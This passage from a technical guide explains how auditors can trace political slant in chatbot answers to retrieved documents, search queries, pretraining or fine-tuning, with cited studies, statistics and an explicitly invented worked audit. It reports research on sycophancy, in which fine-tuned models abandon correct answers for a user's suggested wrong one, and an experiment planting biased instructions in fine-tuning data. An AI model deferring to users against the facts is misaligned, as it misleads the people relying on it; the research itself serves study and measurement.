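The articles' values also depend on the model. If A and B argue their cases equally well and equally strongly, A's larger value means that the model gives A more weight. An auditor who treated −0.38 as a property of the article would blame its publisher for the model's weighting.

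New answers vary from run to run, so this takes far more work than scoring a fixed text. If the slant of single answers has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 200 answers has a standard error of about 0.035, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.05. At 200 answers per condition, the four conditions in the table would need 800 answers. Ten separate documents have 1,024 combinations and would need more than 200,000 answers, so sorting them into a few groups, such as left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral pages, is more practical. Three groups have eight combinations and need 1,600 answers.

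The result describes how the model typically answers from those documents, which may not match the answer someone complained about. If that answer had a slant of −0.80, and 200 new answers from the same documents average −0.05, it was probably a chance outlier that neither the documents nor the model's usual behavior would explain.

To trace an omission, the auditor can count how often the omitted fact appears in the model's answers. Suppose the job-loss estimate appears in 10% of answers when the model has all its documents, and in 90% when it has only the report that contains both estimates. The other documents are then causing the model to leave the figure out. If the figure appears in only 10% of answers even when the report is the only document, the cause is more likely to be the model or its instructions. The auditor should also test the report with the two estimates in the opposite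 order, in case the model tends to use whichever comes first.

Multiple-choice questions allow a narrower test that takes less computation. The auditor can measure slant as the difference between the log-probabilities of the conservative and liberal options, and recalculate it after each deletion without generating any text. Liaw and colleagues' method could in principle speed this up, because it accepts measures other than the probability of an answer, but it has to trace the calculation back through the model. There is no simple way to do that with a judge's rating of newly written text, so generating repeated answers remains the main option for testing tone and emphasis.

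## Telling pretraining from fine-tuning

If a slant persists with search off and under a neutral system prompt, it probably comes from the weights. The simplest way to test which stage of training produced it is to put the same questions to a base model, which has been pretrained but not fine-tuned, and to the fine-tuned model built from it. If both lean the same way, pretraining was enough to produce the slant. If only the fine-tuned model leans, fine-tuning either introduced the slant or brought out something latent in the base model.

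### Why base models are hard to question

A base model continues text and has not learned to answer questions. Asked whether the government should raise the minimum wage, it may write three more survey questions or the opening of a news article. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series. He added wording to each question that urged the model to choose an option, but the base models still gave invalid answers 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the conversational models. In a sample of answers, his automatic scorer matched his own reading 93% of the time for the conversational models and only 56% of the time for the base models.

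The conversational models leaned left on most of the tests and the base models did not. But with so many invalid answers and scoring mistakes, a base model with a real lean could easily look neutral. Rozado calls this part of his results inconclusive. Later papers sometimes omit that qualification. Triedman and Shmatikov, for example, cite him as showing that base models are relatively unbiased.

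A fairer comparison changes the task to suit the base model. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, showed each model 60 political questions with the yes-or-no answers of one member of the Swiss parliament, then asked for that person's answer to one more question. After 60 examples, even a base model usually continues with "yes" or "no". The researchers repeated this for 192 members and calculated:

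bias = average predicted probability of "yes" − share of members who answered "yes"

The table gives the bias in percentage points for two of the seven statements tested and the average size of the bias over all seven.

| Statement | Llama 3.1 8B base | Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 70B base | Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child does best with one parent at home full-time | +17.7 | −28.9 | +21.0 | −26.5 |
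| Digitalization offers far more opportunities than risks | −26.8 | −73.1 | −23.5 | +0.9 |
| Average size, all seven statements | 12.8 | 28.7 | 9.2 | 9.4 |

Fine-tuning reversed the bias on parenting in both models. On digitalization, it nearly removed the bias in the larger model and made it much worse in the smaller one. The larger model's average bias hardly changed, so an auditor who reported only averages would conclude that fine-tuning had no effect on it. One weakness of the method is that predicting a politician's answer is a different task from giving one's own. Models that predicted badly tended to have larger bias scores. The base version of another model, OLMo 7B, predicted "no" every time.

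Sentence openings work even better for base models. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 openings to the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model wrote that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The fine-tuned model described Medicare for All neutrally and gave the arguments on both sides of the abortion debate. In an average over many topics, the base model's left- and right-leaning completions could cancel out, leaving both models near zero, so an auditor should report the spread of scores as well as the average.

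Base models can also look unbiased because they respond weakly to everything in the prompt. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten base models with their fine-tuned versions on hiring decisions. Fine-tuning increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black applicants by 413% and the penalty for disabled applicants by 152%. But it also increased the weight the models gave to every qualification, by 235% to 352%.

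Relative to the weight on qualifications, the advantage for women therefore grew by only 10% to 48% and the advantage for Black applicants by 13% to 53%, while the disability penalty, which grew in the published percentages, shrank by 25% to 44%. The results differ because the published percentages measure how much more an applicant's identity changes the decision, whereas the recalculated ones measure how much identity counts compared with merit.

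### Swapping the fine-tuning data between models

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can't show whether different fine-tuning data would have had the same effect. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this with a method they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. If biases come from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases, whereas if they come from pretraining, the similarity should be between models with the same pretrained base.

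The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, is the bias score. The distance between two models' lists of 32 scores measures how different their biases are.

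Fine-tuning is also partly random, because a number called the seed determines things like the order of the training examples. Itzhak and colleagues ran every combination with three seeds. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another, so a single fine-tuning run is weak evidence about where a bias came from. Even when averaged over seeds, the scores correlated only moderately with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5), although the researchers had also used a training method that needs less compute and, for T5, a much smaller sample of the data.

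The models clustered by pretraining. Models with different bases were on average 12% further apart than models with the same base, whereas models with different instruction data were only 4% further apart than models with the same data. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without labels reproduced the split by base model almost exactly. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

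The 12% gap is a tendency, and there is still plenty of variation within each group. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining data, so "pretraining" here covers everything about the base model. If both instruction datasets had shifted both models in the same direction, the comparison would not have shown it, because grouping can detect only differences between models.

On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored 0.04 before its original fine-tuning and −0.32 after it, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Neither base model had much bias, so a before-and-after comparison alone would suggest that fine-tuning caused it. But after cross-tuning, most versions of OLMo stayed negative and most versions of T5 stayed positive, so the base model largely determined the bias's direction. Because pretraining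 and fine-tuning interacted to produce the bias, there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

### Why sycophancy gives a different answer

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about another group of biases. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C, or a fake earlier turn in which the model chose C. They counted how often a model that was right without the cue switched to the wrong answer the cue suggested.

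| Model family | Switches, base model | Switches, fine-tuned model (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,680 |

These counts depend partly on how many of the plain questions each model got right, since a model can switch only from a right answer. Gupta and colleagues avoid that problem for OLMo 2 by giving rates. The base model switched on 5.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the rate was 57.7%.

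The researchers also looked for a direction in the models' activations that separates cases where the fine-tuned model gave in from cases where it resisted. They conclude that fine-tuning, which they call alignment tuning, amplified this direction three- to fivefold. However, that figure compares two different measures, because the researchers subtracted the effect of question difficulty for the base models but not for the fine-tuned ones.

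Their other results allow a more even comparison if we measure how far each direction's AUROC exceeds 0.5, the value expected by chance. For a user's suggested answer, the excess is 0.33 in the fine-tuned models and 0.20 in the base models, a ratio of about 1.7. For the other five cues in the comparison, it averages 0.23 and 0.04, a ratio of about 6. The base models apparently represented a user's suggestion internally but rarely followed it.

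Qwen is the exception. Its developers write in their technical report that they used earlier fine-tuned Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, which may explain this. Gupta and colleagues couldn't test whether it caused the switching. If it did, a base model can pick up habits from another model's fine-tuning, and researchers who compare it with its own fine-tuned version would wrongly trace those habits to pretraining.

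The two studies differ partly because Gupta and colleagues asked what changed after fine-tuning, while Itzhak and colleagues asked what made fine-tuned models differ from one another. They also studied different biases. To defer to a user, a model has to treat part of its input as the opinion of someone it is helping, and conversational fine-tuning teaches it to do that. Associations between social groups and occupations are common in ordinary text, so a base model can learn them without fine-tuning. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning generally raised models' expertise scores but left the ranking of demographic groups largely unchanged.

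Hiring decisions fall in between, and the effect of fine-tuning depends on the group. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), post-training shifted decisions slightly towards Black and female applicants and more strongly away from applicants over 40. Developers may have worked harder to prevent discrimination by race and gender than by age.

Results also depend on how directly a test mentions a group. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models short descriptions of people, such as job applicants and prospective tenants. When a description explicitly stated a person's background, fine-tuned models often favored marginalized groups, but negative biases towards the same groups persisted in less explicit tests. Questions that name a party or an ideology could cause the same problem in an audit of political slant, so auditors should also include questions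 that raise the same issues without the labels.

### Political slant in open training data

Early work showed that either pretraining or fine-tuning can create a political slant. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining language models on partisan text, and the models' political leanings shifted. Those leanings also affected how the models classified hate speech and misinformation. Rozado used a modest amount of fine-tuning data to move models to chosen positions on the political spectrum. Neither experiment shows which stage produced the slant people find in commercial chatbots.

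Rozado's 2024 results suggested that the slant came from fine-tuning, but his next study weakened that case. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), models wrote policy recommendations instead of answering tests, and a judge model labeled the political viewpoints in them. The base models' recommendations were also mostly left-leaning, though generally less so than the conversational models'. Other evidence still points to fine-tuning. Weeber and colleagues cite work by Faulborn and others (2025) in which base models were relatively neutral and instruction-tuned models leaned left.

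A few developers publish their training data, so researchers can look for the slant there. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the data behind three open models and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also measured the documents' stance on eight policy issues, including migration and social welfare, and compared it with that of the model trained on those documents.

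| Training data | Use | Left- or right-leaning share | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 6.0% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 4.9% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 4.5% | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 6.2% | 2.6 | 0.66 (not significant) |
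| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.6% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference training | 2.3% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

All six datasets contain more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, and the fine-tuning data are the most lopsided. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier identified 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones in a test on news.

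The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would match another model's data almost as well as its own. A correlation also measures the pattern of stances across issues, not their strength, so fine-tuning could have made the base models' weak stances much stronger without changing it. The base version of OLMo 3 provides better evidence. It already showed the same pattern across issues before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't have created that pattern.

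Fine-tuning data can still greatly change what a model says. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations with GPT-3.5) and Alpaca (synthetic instructions and answers). They tested the models repeatedly during training, using 550 questions about contested topics. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Alpaca raised that share by only 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15. Most of the change came early in training.

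Nobody designed either dataset to teach political views. In a sample of relevant examples, 72.3% of those from WildChat were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive, so the models seem to have copied the most common stance in their training examples. Alpaca's examples supported whatever the topic was, which looks more like agreeableness than a left lean. WildChat's neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5. If so, OpenAI's fine-tuning decisions affected models from Meta and Alibaba through a public dataset.

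Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference datasets barely changed the models' stances, although people often blame political slant on the raters who choose between the answers. The two answers in a pair usually took much the same position and differed in style. When the researchers built pairs with opposing positions, one common training method, DPO, raised support for immigration by 53 points. Another, PPO, changed almost nothing, because it penalizes moving away from the earlier model. Raters can therefore introduce a slant, but only if the answers they compare differ politically and the training method allows the model's stances to change.

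In the open models these studies tested, pretraining appears to produce a mild left lean on many issues. Supervised fine-tuning then strongly affects how much of that lean the model expresses, or whether it answers neutrally instead. Ceron and colleagues could follow only OLMo 3 through every training stage, and Bhatia and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion weights, so larger models may differ.

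### Do the aims of alignment produce a left lean?

Some of the slant may follow from developers' goals. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. Training for harmlessness discourages hate speech, exclusion and discrimination, which he describes as concerns of progressive ethics. Training for honesty favors expert consensus, and denial of climate change or vaccine effectiveness is more common on the far right. He cites an experiment by Fulay and others (2024) in which making models more truthful increased their left lean. Values that matter more to conservatives, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity, don't appear in developers' guidelines. Hagendorff concludes that calling this lean a bias and trying to remove it works against alignment.

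He is right that an even split is a bad baseline on a question such as whether vaccines work. But his argument applies to fewer disputes than his conclusion does. Honesty doesn't settle whether to raise the minimum wage, because a model can honestly report both that a raise would lift people out of poverty and that it would eliminate jobs. Avoiding harm doesn't settle it either, because poverty and unemployment are both harmful. To reach a left-wing answer, a developer has to decide that one harm counts for more, and another developer could decide otherwise. Current guidelines make a left lean likely but not inevitable, since leaving loyalty and authority out of them was also a choice.

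Evidence about where the slant originates also weakens Hagendorff's argument, which assumes that the slant arises mainly after pretraining and relies partly on Rozado's inconclusive result for base models. If base models already lean left, as Rozado's later study and the OLMo 3 results indicate, the aims of alignment can't be the only cause. The growth of the disability penalty in hiring is also hard to explain by harm avoidance, which should have reduced it.

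Another reply, from Tam, is that the tests may produce part of the lean. A question that allows only "agree" or "disagree" prevents a model from giving the balanced answer it would otherwise write, and the forced choices may happen to match progressive positions. The fine-tuned Llama model did write balanced text when its answers were open-ended. This is evidence that open-ended answers don't have to lean left, but it comes from one small model, and an answer that lists both sides can still favor one through emphasis. Barmettler found that leading models looked left-wing on a questionnaire but centrist on real referendums, which also suggests that alignment doesn't fix a model's position on every kind of question.

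Tam's measurements of the model's activations suggest the balance may be fragile. Fine-tuning greatly narrowed the range of activations along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets, but didn't remove the direction. In Tam's earlier work, pushing the fine-tuned model's activations along this direction made its text more partisan, though sometimes in favor of the party opposite the intended one. A user who reveals their political identity might have a similar effect.

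### Tracing a slant to particular training texts

Training-data attribution tries to identify which training examples caused a given output. It resembles context attribution, except that the candidates are millions or billions of training documents instead of the few in the context. The direct test would remove a document, retrain the model and see what changes, but retraining a large model even once is extremely expensive. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

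influence of example i on f = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

For an audit of slant, f could be the log-probability of the conservative answer to a question minus that of the liberal one. The gradient ∇f shows how f would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights, and ∇ℓᵢ does the same for the model's error on example i. H describes how the total training error curves around the final weights, and its inverse converts one example's gradient into the change in weights that retraining would produce. A positive score means that counting the example more heavily in training would shift the model toward the conservative answer.

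For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which is rarely true of large models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) instead trains one copy of the model towards an output and another away from it, then looks for the training examples whose error differs most between the copies. The method's scores agreed closely with the results of retraining models from scratch. It can trace style as well as facts, so it would help trace tone.

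Planting a slant in the training data tests these methods against a known answer. *f-INE* (2025) added 50 biased instructions about each of several subjects, including Joe Biden, to a clean fine-tuning dataset. One example answers a question about Biden's diplomacy accurately and then adds that critics see the efforts as "more about optics than effective change". A good method should rank such examples among the most influential when the resulting model speaks badly of Biden. *f-INE* also accounts for randomness in training, since an example that looks influential in one run may not in the next.

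Real slant is harder to trace than planted slant. If it comes from a very large corpus with two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, no single document has much influence, so a list of the ten most influential would explain almost none of the slant. It makes more sense to add up the influence scores for whole groups of documents, such as all opinion articles from one side, and to check the result by training small models with and without the group.

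Different methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method gives an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. An auditor can guard against this by naming the methods before running them and reporting all the results.

If the corpus is open, an auditor can also search it directly. Ceron and colleagues describe a study by a different Xu and others (2025), who extracted training documents related to 32 US Supreme Court cases and found that the models' stances correlated strongly with those in the data. Searching shows what a model could have learned from, but a matching passage may have had no effect. A model can also reach a position by generalizing from documents on other subjects.

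Wang and colleagues used a similar approach to explain the disability penalty. In the safety portion of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, 4.6% of examples mentioned disability, 5.8% mentioned gender and 5.1% mentioned race. Among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. The researchers say they traced the asymmetry in hiring to this imbalance. That is plausible, but counts from one model family aren't enough to establish it. A direct test would be to add the missing examples, fine-tune again and check whether the penalty falls.

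### When the base model is unavailable

The companies behind the most widely used chatbots generally don't release their base models or training data, but outsiders can still compare successive versions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with matched job applications. OpenAI's 2023 model favored applicants with White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favored those with Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no significant gap.

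The paper suggests that successive rounds of fine-tuning first overcorrected a bias from pretraining and then settled near neutrality. That would fit the results from open models, but OpenAI may have changed the pretraining data between versions as well. Comparing versions shows that the slant of a company's models can change, but not which stage of training changed it. The comparison is more useful if the company confirms that two versions share a base model. If the system prompt and other settings are also the same, any difference beyond ordinary variation must come from later training.

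Open models are only a loose guide to what is likely in a closed one. The four pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined had similar political content even though their developers had filtered them differently, so a closed model pretrained mostly on web text may well have started with a mild left lean. Its fine-tuning data are much harder to guess, given how differently WildChat and Alpaca affected the same base model. A balanced answer from the finished product is also weak evidence about the base model, because fine-tuning can train a model that wrote partisan text to write balanced text.

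An outside auditor of a closed model can establish that a slant persists without retrieved documents and describe how it changes between versions, but attributing it to pretraining or to the company's raters would be speculation. The company could settle much of the question without releasing any weights. It could run the same test on the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the final version, then publish the scores with the rates of invalid answers and refusals. Researchers have already made this kind of comparison for Google's Gemini, a closed model. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels, Conmy and others, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, which reports that supervised fine-tuning also accounts for much of the model's safety behavior.

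## A complete audit worked through with numbers

An auditor can combine search-off tests, source substitution, replayed searches and base-model comparisons to divide one slant score among its causes. The audit below and all its numbers are invented. A chatbot answers 200 disputed policy questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. Scores run from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative).

The auditor asks each question under four conditions, keeping the wording, system prompt and instructions the same. In the mirrored condition, the auditor replaces each document that the live search found with a document of similar quality from the other side. The replacement takes the same place in the list, because a document's position can change its influence.

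| Condition | Slant of the documents | Slant of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Live search | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| Balanced documents | 0 | −0.175 |
| Mirrored documents | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Search off | no documents | −0.30 |

### The inherited part and the model's own part

Between live search and mirrored documents, the slant of the documents rises by 1.00 and the slant of the answers by 0.45. The sensitivity follows directly:

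sensitivity = (0.05 − (−0.40)) ÷ (0.50 − (−0.50)) = 0.45

inherited slant = 0.45 × (−0.50) = −0.225

remainder = −0.40 − (−0.225) = −0.175

The remainder is the model's own slant. It equals the score the auditor measured separately with balanced documents, so the answers seem to follow a straight line over this range. If balanced documents had given −0.30 instead, replacing the live documents with them would have removed only 0.10 of the slant, and the auditor should report that figure, not the −0.225 calculated from the line.

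Balanced documents bring the score from −0.40 to −0.175, but a search-off test alone would have suggested that even the best possible documents could only bring it to −0.30. Subtracting the search-off score from the live score gives −0.40 − (−0.30) = −0.10, which would attribute only a quarter of the slant to search.

The subtraction is misleading because it combines two opposing effects. Adding balanced documents moves the answers 0.125 to the right, and the slant of the live documents then moves them 0.225 to the left. In real data the result can have the wrong sign, as it did for Llama 8B in the political test by Kim and colleagues.

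### Queries, ranking and training

The auditor next replays the searches with neutral queries, using the same search tool. These retrieve documents with a slant of −0.20, compared with −0.50 for the queries the model wrote. The model's queries therefore account for −0.30 of the documents' slant, and the index and ranking for −0.20. Multiplying each by the sensitivity gives an effect on the answers of −0.135 from the queries and −0.09 from the index and ranking. Both figures are based on the model reading every page the search returns. If it opens only some, the −0.135 also includes the effect of its choice of pages.

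The developer also lets the auditor test the base model, with worked examples in the prompt so that it answers in the right format. The base model scores −0.05 with balanced documents, so the auditor attributes the remaining −0.125 of the model's own slant to fine-tuning.

| Cause | Calculation | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Index and ranking | 0.45 × (−0.20) | −0.09 |
| The model's queries | 0.45 × (−0.30) | −0.135 |
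| Base model | measured | −0.05 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.175 − (−0.05) | −0.125 |
| Total | | −0.40 |

The four parts add up to the live score, but whether most of the slant comes from the model or from retrieval depends on how the auditor classifies the queries. If the auditor counts them as part of retrieval, retrieval accounts for −0.225, or 56% of the slant. If the auditor counts them as the model's behavior, the model accounts for −0.31, or more than three-quarters. A company that wants to blame the web can therefore choose the first rule, and its critics can choose the second, using the same numbers.

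The auditor can calculate the score that each repair should produce. With neutral queries, the score should be −0.175 + 0.45 × (−0.20), or −0.265. With the original queries but none of the slant from fine-tuning, it should be −0.275. The auditor can test the first prediction immediately by giving the model the documents that the neutral queries retrieved. If the score isn't close to −0.265, something in the calculation is wrong, perhaps because those documents also differ in quality.

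Fine-tuning may also have changed the model's sensitivity. Suppose the base model's sensitivity is only 0.20. With the live documents it would score −0.05 + 0.20 × (−0.50), or −0.15, and fine-tuning would account for −0.25 of the −0.40. Of that −0.25, −0.125 arises because the fine-tuned model follows slanted documents more closely. The auditor can again choose whether to attribute this part to fine-tuning or to the documents, and so should also measure and report the base model's sensitivity.

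### How certain the numbers are

Suppose the scores in each condition have a standard deviation of 0.5 across questions, and so do the differences between any two conditions. With 200 questions, the 95% margin of error for a difference is:

1.96 × 0.5 ÷ √200 ≈ 0.07

This relies on comparing the conditions question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. Some questions draw left-leaning answers in every condition, and the auditor removes that shared variation by subtracting one answer's score from the other's on each question. If each condition used different questions, the margin would be about 0.10.

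The sensitivity is therefore 0.45 ± 0.07, if the documents' scores are exact. The inherited part is half the difference between the live and mirrored scores, so its margin is about 0.035. Fine-tuning's −0.125 ± 0.07 is clearly below zero, but the base model's −0.05 may not be, because its interval runs from −0.12 to +0.02. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when a comparison is this close, even a modest bias left in the judge's scores can produce a false claim about direction.

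Retrieval's estimated share of the slant is 56%, but the audit can't establish that it is larger than the model's own share. If the answers' slant changes linearly with the documents' slant, the inherited part is larger only when mirrored documents push the answers past zero. The answers reached +0.05 with a margin of error of about 0.07, so they may not have passed zero. The audit does support the other verdict, which counts the model's queries in its share, because the two parts, −0.31 and −0.09, are much further apart.

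Reducing the margin to 0.03 takes many more questions:

(1.96 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 1,070

Even then, a real difference of 0.03 would be statistically significant only about half the time. Miller's formula for detecting it 80% of the time replaces 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which raises the number needed to about 2,180. Asking each question several times also helps, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of a score, but no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds of it.

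These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but ten questions about the minimum wage are related. When Miller allowed for related questions in a reading test, the standard error tripled. A similar correction here would widen the margin from 0.07 to about 0.21, which is larger than the effect of fine-tuning. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that the correction is too small if the questions fall into only a few groups. An auditor with 200 questions should spread them over many topics.

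More questions won't reduce the error from relying on one judge model or one wording of its prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that in tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that accounted for such choices. For the safety test, he projected that using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the original cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

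Some of this error cancels when the same judge scores both conditions. Suppose the judge places every answer and document 0.10 too far to the left. The sensitivity is still 0.45, because the error shifts every score equally. But the live documents really lean by −0.40 and the answers by −0.30, so the auditor would have overstated both the inherited part, which is really −0.18, and the model's own slant, which is really −0.12.

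### From results to a diagnosis

The table assumes a neutral system prompt and the same questions throughout.

| Result | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Answers follow the documents' slant and score near zero with balanced documents | The slant is inherited |
| Answers lean the same way whichever side the documents favor | The slant is the model's own |
| Answers follow the documents but still lean when the documents are balanced | Both contribute, as in the invented audit |
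| The model's queries retrieve slanted pages, and neutral queries retrieve balanced ones | The model's queries slant the documents |
| Neutral queries retrieve pages that are just as slanted | The ranking or the supply of pages slants the documents |
| Base and fine-tuned models lean equally with balanced documents | Pretraining was enough to produce the slant |
| Only the fine-tuned model leans with balanced documents | Fine-tuning introduced the slant or brought it out |
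| Scores are the same with search on and off | Undecided, because the effect of having documents may cancel the effect of their slant |
| The slant disappears with search off, but refusals rise sharply | Undecided, because the model may only have stopped answering |
| Citations lean to one side | Undecided, because the cited pages may not have affected the answers |
| The base model scores near zero, but many of its answers are invalid | Undecided, because invalid answers can hide a lean |
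| The difference between two conditions is smaller than its margin | Undecided, because the test may be too small |

Auditors often misread the last of these results as proof that a change had no effect. An auditor can show that an effect is negligible only if the whole interval lies within bounds chosen beforehand. With bounds of ±0.05, 200 questions can never be enough, because the margin alone is 0.07.

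*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such bounds and also tests its method by comparing two samples from the same model, where there is no real difference to detect. The method it builds on also includes changes with a known effect. An auditor of slant could run the live condition twice, then add an instruction to favor one side and check that the scores reflect it.

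### What each party can establish

Outsiders usually test a model through its API, the interface that lets software send it questions directly. A deployer also controls the system prompt and sometimes the search. Only the developer has every version of the model.

| Question | Outsider with API access | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How closely does the model follow its documents? | Can measure it by putting documents in the prompt | Can measure it under its own system prompt | Can measure it |
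| Did the model's queries or the search engine slant the documents? | Can tell only if the API reports queries and results | Can tell if it runs its own search | Can tell, though an outside engine's ranking may stay hidden |
| Did pretraining or fine-tuning produce the model's own slant? | Can test it only if the base model is public | Can test it only if the base model is public | Can test every stage |
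| Do ordinary users see the same slant? | Has to test the consumer product separately | Can check its own product | Can check its own products |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator only send questions and read answers. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as token probabilities, and white-box access adds activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Black-box access is enough to measure sensitivity, but token probabilities make multiple-choice scores more precise because the auditor doesn't have to estimate each option's probability from repeated answers.

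An auditor with white-box access to only the finished model can't determine where in training a slant arose, because that access doesn't include the base model. For that, the auditor needs the earlier versions or what *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation and the company's internal test results.

APIs differ in how much of a search they reveal. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, three times each, through both the API and the consumer website. ChatGPT's API listed an average of 37 pages that the search returned and 3 that the answer cited, so an outsider can compare the two sets. Gemini's API listed only the sources attached to the answer, which rules out that comparison.

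The API and the website also cited different sources. For the same question at nearly the same moment, they shared on average 12% of domains for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. Some of the difference is ordinary variation, since repeating a question on the website gave overlaps of only 26% and 30%. The rest could come from different models, instructions or search settings, but the researchers couldn't tell which.

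A chatbot and its API can give different results even without web search. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared seven chatbot systems with their APIs. They disabled web search, except in Gemini, which they instructed not to use it. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs on average. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.3 through the API but worse on the website. Adding published copies of the chatbots' system prompts barely narrowed the gaps. A slant score from an API therefore may not apply to the chatbot, so the auditor should repeat at least part of the test on the product that people use.

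OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the strictest obligations of the EU's Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, 2026). These include independent audits, and vetted researchers will be able to request data for research on systemic risks such as effects on elections, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). It isn't yet clear whether that data will include the queries ChatGPT writes.

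### What an audit report should state

Published evaluations often leave out information readers need to judge them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says a report should give the auditor's level of assurance, reasoning and reservations along with the conclusions.

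For an audit of slant, other people can check the result if the report includes:

- the product and exact model version, the dates, location and account settings, the system prompt, and whether the tests used the API or the consumer product
- every question, search query, retrieved page and answer, with page addresses and retrieval times where copyright prevents publication
- what a score of zero means, which judges scored the texts, and how often they agreed with people
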